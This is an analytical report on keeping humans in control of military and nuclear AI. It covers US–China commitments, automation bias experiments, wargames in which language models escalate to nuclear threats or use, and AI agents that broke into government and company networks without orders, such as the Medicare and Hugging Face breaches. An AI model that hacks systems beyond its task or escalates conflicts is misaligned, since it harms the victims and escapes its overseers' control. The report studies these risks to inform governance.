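In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and similar commitments. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a commitment in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.

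The 2024 wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. An AI system could still interpret the satellite data used to warn a president of incoming missiles, or write the list of possible responses. Stated American policy goes further. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It is not clear what a person would have to do to count as informing the president, and an analyst who passes on an AI-written summary might qualify.

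The US military considers a person "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until they have selected the target and authorised the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states have no shared understanding of these terms or of "human control" itself. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

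The newest commitment is broader and even vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in an interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from him. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that "SI", the administration's abbreviation for AI of all kinds, makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

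These would have very different effects. Under the broad version, a person would have to be involved every time a drone picked a target. Under the narrow one, a general could approve an offensive on Monday and let AI choose targets for the rest of the week. Bessent did not define "major" either, so a cyberattack on a power grid might or might not count. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. (Whether either side could check that the other was keeping it is a further problem.)

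The United States could probably keep the narrow version without changing anything. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that selects its own targets can meet the standard.

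The Pentagon has also resisted letting a supplier set stricter limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The government might have objected to a company's veto even if it intended to keep people in charge. Still, the dispute leaves the Pentagon to decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

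International rules do not settle the question. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for years without producing a treaty. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a May 2025 draft that would have states act against people's tendency to trust machines too much. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a separate, non-binding declaration that calls for states to train the people who use military AI. Russia says it supports human control of weapons, but it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

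New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders were unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. This is probably true of the United States and China. A promise about warning systems, or about how much time a leader should have to decide, would have been harder to make and restricted them more.

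### What a person can add

The best-known argument for human involvement is based on a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when computers analysing satellite data reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his duty officer that it was a false alarm, and the officer passed this up the chain of command. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* recounts that the system had mistaken sunlight glinting off cloud tops for missiles.

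Petrov had several reasons to doubt the computer. He knew it had glitches, because the Soviet Union had rushed it into service only months earlier. Technicians told him that they could not find the missiles on radar. He also could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A computer could have compared the satellite data with the radar, but a programmer in 1983 would have had to think of that last objection in advance. (A current language model might well raise it.)

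People may also hesitate in ways that machines do not. Kenneth Payne, who has tested language models in simulated nuclear crises, suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI may not fully inherit this fear. Accountability could also restrain people. A court can punish an officer for an unlawful attack but cannot punish software, so the officer has a personal reason to be careful. But the officer may also fear punishment for failing to respond to a real attack, and it is not obvious which fear would be stronger in a crisis.

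People in the loop have also caused disasters. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system with their own mistaken judgement. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating some decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, but warn that AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively.

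Petrov's case is famous because he was right, so it is weak evidence of how often people catch a machine's mistakes. A person mainly adds another chance to notice an error. This helps a lot if the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes, but very little if the person knows only what the machine has reported.

### Too little time

AI already helps the US military choose targets much faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people the work that had required more than 2,000 support staff in a targeting cell during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

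Commanders still make these decisions, but each may have far more to check. For example, a person who reviews 500 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to compare a target with separate intelligence, that person can do so for only 120 of the 500.

The most important human decision may come before operators review individual targets. Some initial reports from Gaza claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review people the Lavender system had identified as possible targets. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, the commanders made much of the decision when they set that level, and an operator who carefully followed their rules would have had limited power to correct a bad one.

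Nuclear decisions are much rarer, so a leader would not have hundreds to review, but could still have very little time. AI could also make leaders hurry without replacing them. Edward Geist of RAND says that if AI led them to attack first out of fear of a disarming strike, it would be making war more likely even though humans were still "quote-unquote in control". A promise to keep a person in the decision does not reduce this fear.

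A rival's automation could further shorten the time people have to decide. If one navy's drones respond in a second while another's wait a minute for approval, the slower navy may lose its drones before anyone can approve a response. It then has a strong reason to let its drones fire without approval. A person moved from in the loop to on the loop can only interrupt an attack, and has no real influence over a fight that ends in seconds. A mutual promise to wait for human approval would be useful because each side could accept being slower if it trusted the other to be slow too.

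### Too much trust, or too little

"Automation bias" is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. "Algorithm aversion" is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. People who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

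Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

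In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and their colleague Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer:

| | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
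| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for thinking about false alarms because it leaves out trials where the advice was correct. It also adjusts for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source as well tested and 4.6% when they did not, while the comparison group changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

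This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers who already knew more about AI, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also could not test what happens when a system fails to give a warning and the person does not notice. The high rate of rejected advice is harder to interpret, because some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

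Even a low error rate can be dangerous if alarms are frequent. Suppose a warning system produced ten false alarms during a long crisis, and the officer on duty had an independent 8% chance of believing each one. The chance of believing at least one would be about 57%. At 18%, it would be about 86%. If a second officer with separate information and the same 8% error rate also had to be convinced, the chance that both would believe the same false alarm at least once would fall to about 6%. A second officer looking at the same screen would help much less. The 8% and 18% rates come from a game about aircraft and are not estimates for nuclear warning, but separate information would help there too.

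Better AI will not necessarily solve this. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. They get used to it being right and stop checking. A better system makes fewer mistakes, but a person may catch a smaller share of them. Petrov distrusted his computer partly because it was new and unreliable, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years might have reported an attack.

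### Automating retaliation on purpose

Strong states have little reason to give up control of their nuclear weapons, but a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders may be more willing to. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered a response, so they built a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation.

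*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system that monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If the system could not establish a communications link with the country's top leaders, it automatically gave a lower-level official the authority to launch. A person still made the final decision, so a promise to keep a human involved might not have ruled the system out. But that person would have been cut off from the leadership and would have received the warning of an attack from a machine, which is hardly what most people mean by human control.

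A system like Dead Hand might make leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm. If they are sure that their country will retaliate even if they die, they can wait to find out whether a warning is real. But the system could mistake some other disaster, combined with a communications failure, for an attack, and hackers could try to trigger it. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own version.

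A weaker state might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction. NATO might be more likely to believe it if a computer would launch the weapons as soon as it detected NATO forces, because Russian leaders would no longer have to make a suicidal choice at the last moment. Automating weapons this way is most tempting for a state that is losing a conventional war, and faster AI-enabled warfare could quickly put more states in that position.

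Schwartz and Horowitz presented a hypothetical Russian threat to more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. They told some respondents that the threat was automated and others that people controlled it. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made the MPs nine points more willing to back down, although they did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of the risk and unwilling to take the chance.

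The nine-point effect on MPs is a difference of only four or five people if the researchers divided the group of about 100 evenly. Respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this without revealing how the system worked, and they would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid adopting such a system because it could malfunction. But one such system would be enough to create that risk, and the states most likely to adopt one may be those least interested in a US–China promise.

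They think the best protection against such threats is for nuclear-armed states to make sure their forces can survive an attack. This would also reduce the incentive to build a defensive dead hand. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive even against advanced AI, leaders who understood this would have less reason to automate retaliation.

### When language models play the leaders

A leader who keeps the final decision may still choose from options that an AI system has written, so it matters what such systems recommend in a crisis. In the study with the most alarming results, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions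 ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne scored actions on a scale up to 1,000 and counted everything from 450 upwards, which included a threat of strategic nuclear attack, scored at 850. In one game Claude chose that threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". It is still worrying that threats this serious were so common.

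GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios, but the result is worth taking seriously because the difference is large and real crises often come with deadlines.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had already chosen a wide nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, so there was little room for an accident to escalate the conflict without causing all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

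Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to choose how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of these answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

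In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), most language models launched a nuclear strike nearly every time. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups:

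| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a crisis, with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against another model | Tactical level or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but with a time limit | Tactical level or above in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, with certain victory for launching | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

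These figures do not measure how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Each researcher decided what counted as winning and what the model knew about the consequences. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A model that treats the task as a game may be more aggressive than one that treats it as a real decision with lives at stake.

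Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt gave a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models showed no such effect. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, so it is unclear whether a system working in either language would advise differently from one working in English.

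AI models can give different answers to the same prompt. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Such inconsistency makes a model an unreliable adviser, but a leader who asked it only once would not notice.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias, since the answers often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But it could mislead a government that uses AI to predict what a rival will do. If American analysts expected North Korea to escalate because a model predicted it, they might recommend striking first.

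### How people compare

None of these three studies included people making the same decisions, so they cannot show whether a human would have been more careful. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with models in an older study, *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. Players first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia vessels. The weapon then killed some of the militia by mistake, and the players had to respond to China's reaction.

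The models often behaved like the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. On some of the others, the models were more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, were more willing to use the AI weapon to select targets. The simulated team members also agreed with each other far too easily, and telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Replacing a real team with an AI imitation might therefore remove someone who, like Petrov, would object.

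The human results also raise some concern. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' decisions. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. But if experienced people set the same rules for a reliable weapon and an unreliable one, their involvement adds less protection than it should.

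*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied simulations with no human decision-makers. In each simulation, one language model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in some form, even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. These models are now very old, and Payne's and Touchent's results are better evidence that the problem persists.

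*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about autonomous forces rather than AI advisers. Human players managed a future crisis in Asia in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. This was a single game with hypothetical technology, so it shows one way escalation could happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

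Simulations like these are good at showing what changes a decision, because a researcher can repeat the same crisis hundreds of times with and without a deadline, which is impossible with real crises. They are much worse at estimating the chance of a real war, because players know that nobody will die and models may not treat the situation as real. Jensen and colleagues measured what models recommend, and Kahn and her colleagues measured how people respond to advice about aircraft. The largest gap is that no one in these studies gave officers a language model's recommendations during a nuclear crisis and recorded how often they followed them. Jensen and colleagues call for research on this.

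### What makes human involvement effective

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Petrov's case suggests that a person also needs information from outside the computer, knowledge of its weaknesses, and someone to report doubts to who will accept them. Had he lacked any of these, he might well have passed on the warning.

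Separate information is probably the most valuable, because without it a person can only guess whether the machine is right. A warning officer should be able to see radar data that has not passed through the AI system that processed the satellite images. When a language model gives advice, staff could ask it the same question many times, in different words and languages, and show the leader how much the answers vary. This would take little time and reveal the kind of inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found.

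A military could also require both the person and the machine to identify a threat before it fires. This rule would have prevented the launch that Petrov feared, because he doubted the computer's warning, and it would have saved Flight 655, because the Aegis data contradicted the crew. But it also makes a military more likely to miss a real attack. Suppose the person and the machine err independently, each with a 10% chance of reporting an attack that isn't there and a 10% chance of missing one that is. Requiring both to report an attack cuts false alarms from 10% to 1% but raises missed attacks from 10% to 19%. A single rule would therefore not work for all military decisions. This one suits a state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, since it can still retaliate later, but is much worse for a ship with seconds to shoot down a missile.

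Training helps if it teaches people when to doubt a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends combining it with better design and better procedures. The most effective designs make users think critically and check the answer for themselves. Adding a complicated explanation can backfire, because people who know little about AI may trust the system more without understanding it. Procedures can also undo good training. For example, an officer ordered to follow the algorithm unless they can prove it wrong within a minute will mostly follow it.

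Governments could measure whether officers are using their own judgement by inserting false recommendations into exercises and counting how many they catch. They could also count how often officers reject good advice. If a unit approves everything, including the planted errors, its human review provides no real check. Officers would probably perform better in quiet exercises than in a real crisis, so the exercises should include fatigue, deadlines and pressure from superiors.

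The United States and China could make the Shenzhen understanding more useful by listing the actions that always need a named commander's approval, such as a first strike on the other's territory or a cyberattack on its nuclear command systems. Each could also commit to checking any AI warning against a second source before taking one of those actions in response. They could make these commitments without agreeing on a perfect definition of human control or revealing how their AI works. Each country would benefit if the other's officers had more time to find a mistake.

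## When an AI acts without orders, can a rival tell accident from attack?

A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions covers systems that armies use on purpose, but not an AI that breaks into a foreign network without orders. American companies' models have already done this during testing, so far without causing an international crisis. The victim may be able to work out whose computers the intruder used, but that does not show whether anyone ordered the break-in. The victim will usually need the suspects' help to find that out quickly.

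### Four explanations for one breach

Suppose an AI system built in one country breaks into a ministry's network in another. The victim has at least four explanations to consider, and each calls for a different response:

| What happened | Who chose the target | What the victim would want from the developer's government |
|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the breach | Its officials | An end to the attacks, and perhaps compensation |
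| Someone stole the system and used it | The thief | Help in identifying the thief and finding any copies |
| A customer or employee misused it | That person | An arrest, and an end to the person's access |
| The system acted without orders | No human | Records of what it did, and a shutdown |

An incident could also be partly deliberate and partly accidental. A spy agency might tell an AI agent to collect documents, and the agent might disable a hospital's computers in the process. The agency could truthfully say it never ordered the damage, but the victim would have little reason to treat the incident as an innocent accident.

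The developer's nationality is weak evidence of who is responsible. Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, so an attack by one of them may have nothing to do with China. American companies mostly run their best models on computers they control, which narrows the list of suspects unless somebody has stolen a copy.

The developer may not know what its system has done. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

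A developer that knows its AI acted without orders may not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Even a prompt and honest account might not convince a rival, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

### The Medicare breach

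The best-documented case involving a government is the breach of an Australian health website in June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government site.

OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The test had the agent look up answers online, including how much the Australian government spent on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached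 personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that staff check this inbox once a day and that many messages are hoaxes. Staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

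Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then phoned OpenAI's Sam Altman and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response, and promised money for cyber defences and a local task force.

In November, Albanese announced plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies. The companies would have to notify the government quickly when a model acted against its developer's intentions. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law. The government said it might reform the criminal law.

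The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that existing procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit an incident like this. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they did not consider its wider strategic implications early on. The review noted that AI developers know the most about how their models behave. Australia could confirm for itself that the portal had a weakness, but it relied largely on OpenAI to learn what the agent had been trying to do.

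### The same breach between rivals

Australia had good reasons to believe OpenAI. The company is based in an allied country and reported the breach itself, and health spending statistics are an odd thing for a hostile power to steal. News of the breach came out while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argued that the breach showed why the two powers need to agree on guard rails, because an AI system might now commit a hostile act without any political decision.

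Suppose the agent had been researching China's medical spending and had broken into a Chinese ministry. Chinese investigators might have found it before OpenAI did. They would have seen an unreleased American model, without its usual safeguards, fail at one agency and move on to another, as the Medicare agent did. That behavior looks a lot like a planned operation. If Beijing already saw American AI companies as arms of the state, it would be quick to suspect Washington.

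The target might also have been more alarming. An agent goes wherever it expects to find what its task requires, so a harmless question about fuel supplies or ports could lead it to the same networks a military planner would want to enter.

A delay in reporting would also look worse to a rival. OpenAI waited about four weeks between recording the breach and reporting it. Albanese treated this as a company's bad conduct, but Beijing could easily have seen it as a state cover-up. An American company would probably consult Washington before writing to a Chinese ministry, and Washington might prefer to say nothing, because a warning would reveal a weakness that American spies could use.

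If a state's AI broke into a rival's systems without orders, an early warning from that state would be fairly convincing evidence that the break-in was an accident. A state that had ordered the break-in would be unlikely to report it, because doing so would give up its access. The warning would lose most of its value as evidence once the rival had found the intruder itself.

Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In a dispute between rivals, an early announcement could force a leader to take a public position before anyone knew what had happened.

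### When a denial is worth believing

Suppose Chinese investigators think there is an 80% chance that an American intrusion was an accident and a 20% chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington then says it was an accident, their estimate should not change, because Washington would say so either way.

They then ask for the developer's records of what the agent was told and what it did. Suppose the United States would supply them 90% of the time if it were innocent, and would manage to supply convincing fakes 30% of the time if it were guilty. The chance that it was an accident rises to 92% if the records arrive and falls to 36% if they don't.

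An innocent government also has reasons to refuse to share the records, since they could reveal how the company trains its models and what its unreleased systems can do. If innocent governments refused half the time, a refusal would lower the probability that the incident was an accident only to 74%. A guilty government could then refuse without looking unusual. If governments agreed in advance to share a limited set of records, a refusal would be more suspicious.

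Beijing's decision depends on the investigators' estimate and on how bad it thinks each possible mistake would be. Suppose it thinks retaliating for an accident would be four times as bad as leaving a deliberate attack unanswered. It should retaliate only if it is more than 80% sure that Washington ordered the breach. After the refusal in the first example, it is 64% sure, so it holds back. But if fear of further attacks leads it to consider the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%, and it retaliates on the same evidence.

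These numbers are invented, but the starting estimate of 80% depends on how often AI systems actually break into networks without orders. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and that Google's Gemini hacked several systems by guessing login details. Each genuine accident makes the next claim of an accident more believable, whether or not it is true. A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project could now call it an accident more plausibly than it could a year ago.

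If a state had to pay for the damage its AI caused, whether or not it had ordered the action, it would gain less by lying about its intentions. After the Hugging Face breach, an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to escape responsibility. But this liability would also give a state more reason to hide an accident that nobody had noticed, so the penalty for concealment would need to be much higher than the penalty for the breach.

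Australia can try this with OpenAI because the company wants to do business there. The United States has much less leverage over a Chinese lab with few American customers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept a fine from the other.

### Advising a president who does not know who attacked

RAND studied this kind of uncertainty in Robot Insurgency, a companion to its Two Moonshots exercise. It ran the scenario four times with different people over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The format was the same, a two-hour meeting to advise the president.

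In the first half of the scenario, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after the government had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal any motive.

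Participants focused mainly on attribution because each possible culprit called for a different response. They said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and they would want a forceful response to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. Mobilising against China while asking for its cooperation would be very hard.

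So participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These would give them more time, but perhaps not much. Participants also said that if they could not rule out further attacks, they would lean towards more aggressive action, much as Beijing does in the example above.

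Participants in all four runs thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel set up before any crisis. They also wanted to deter China and others from taking advantage while the United States was busy. Both aims are reasonable, but military moves meant to deter China could make the request for help look insincere.

The exercise probably made attribution too easy. Participants received a confirmed answer after one week, whereas Australia waited nearly three months to learn of a much smaller breach, and learned of it only because the developer confessed. All the roles were American, so the results reveal little about how Beijing would behave. RAND also designed the scenario to explore loss of control, but it did not tell participants this at the start, and people with very different backgrounds ran into the same problem each time.

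### Stopping a system in another country

The developer can usually stop its own system fastest, if it has noticed the problem and the system is still running on machines the developer controls. Otherwise, the owner of the data centre could cut the system off, or the local government could order the owner to do so. The victim can disconnect its own networks, which limits the damage but doesn't stop the system from attacking others.

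RAND's participants wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. If the data centre were in China, either approach would interfere with Chinese infrastructure, and using the weapons could start a war that everyone wanted to avoid.

Asking the state where the system is running to stop it is safer, but that state would have to find the right machines, have legal power over their owners, and persuade companies to act within hours. It would also have to accept that ordinary customers might lose services they rely on. If the system had copied itself abroad, other governments would have to do the same. Afterwards, the victim would want proof that no copies remained, and an end to the attacks would be only partial evidence.

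Participants doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown even on its own territory. They wanted physical switches built into robots and other connected machines, and noted that foreign manufacturers make many of these machines. Colgan and colleagues found that cutting off the power would not be quick. If China asked for a shutdown and the United States could not deliver one, China might conclude that the United States was unwilling.

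Offers of help can look just as hostile. Chinese engineers who came to help contain a system in an American data centre would learn about its security and perhaps about the model. RAND's participants thought it would be valuable to capture and study a copy of a rogue AI, but capturing a rival's AI would also be a way to steal it. If Beijing demanded that an American company switch off its best model after a minor breach, Washington might suspect Beijing of using the breach to slow American AI down.

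Narrower requests would cause less alarm. The victim could ask the developer to stop only the agents involved and leave the model available for other work. It could also ask for records covering only the hours of the intrusion and compare them with its own. A match would show that the developer had identified the right system, although the developer could still have altered the agent's instructions in those records.

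### Whether shared danger brings rivals together

Some people who work on AI policy expect fear of rogue AI to draw the United States and China closer. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a visit to Shanghai and Beijing that April, when they argued that neither country can manage such risks alone. They met researchers, officials and people from industry, and came away believing there was a basis for structured dialogue. This is encouraging, but it comes from three advocates who went there to make that case. Their hosts were also discussing a future risk, not deciding whether to excuse an attack on their own networks.

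RAND's exercise partly supports the hope that rogue AI will bring rivals together, and partly the fear that it will make them more suspicious of each other. Participants discussed moving against China before they knew that an uncontrolled AI was to blame, and favoured working with China once they knew. A shared danger can therefore bring rivals together only after both accept that neither of them was behind it, and they may make the most dangerous decisions before then.

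For rivals to cooperate, the danger also has to be shared. The agents in RAND's scenario attacked systems worldwide, which gave every government a reason to help and made it less likely that any one of them was behind the attack. The Medicare breach affected only one country. If an American system damaged only Chinese networks, Washington would have less to fear from it, and Beijing would have more reason to think the damage was deliberate. Most breaches so far have been small, like the Medicare one, and between rivals such breaches seem more likely to cause suspicion than cooperation.

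Rival governments might recognise an accident sooner if they agreed beforehand on the early signs that people are losing control of an AI. Kelly took to China a method for spotting such signs, based on how intelligence agencies watch for other threats. A state that attacked deliberately could try to fake them, so the most useful signs would be those it would harm itself by faking, such as serious damage to its own networks.

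## Can rival states trust each other's promises about AI?

A government whose AI has broken into a rival's network would benefit from admitting it early. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such admissions. They also agreed to talk about AI risks and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military operations. None of these promises clearly limits what either country may build. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working, and neither government had explained how the other could check that it was keeping its word.

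### From Geneva to Shenzhen

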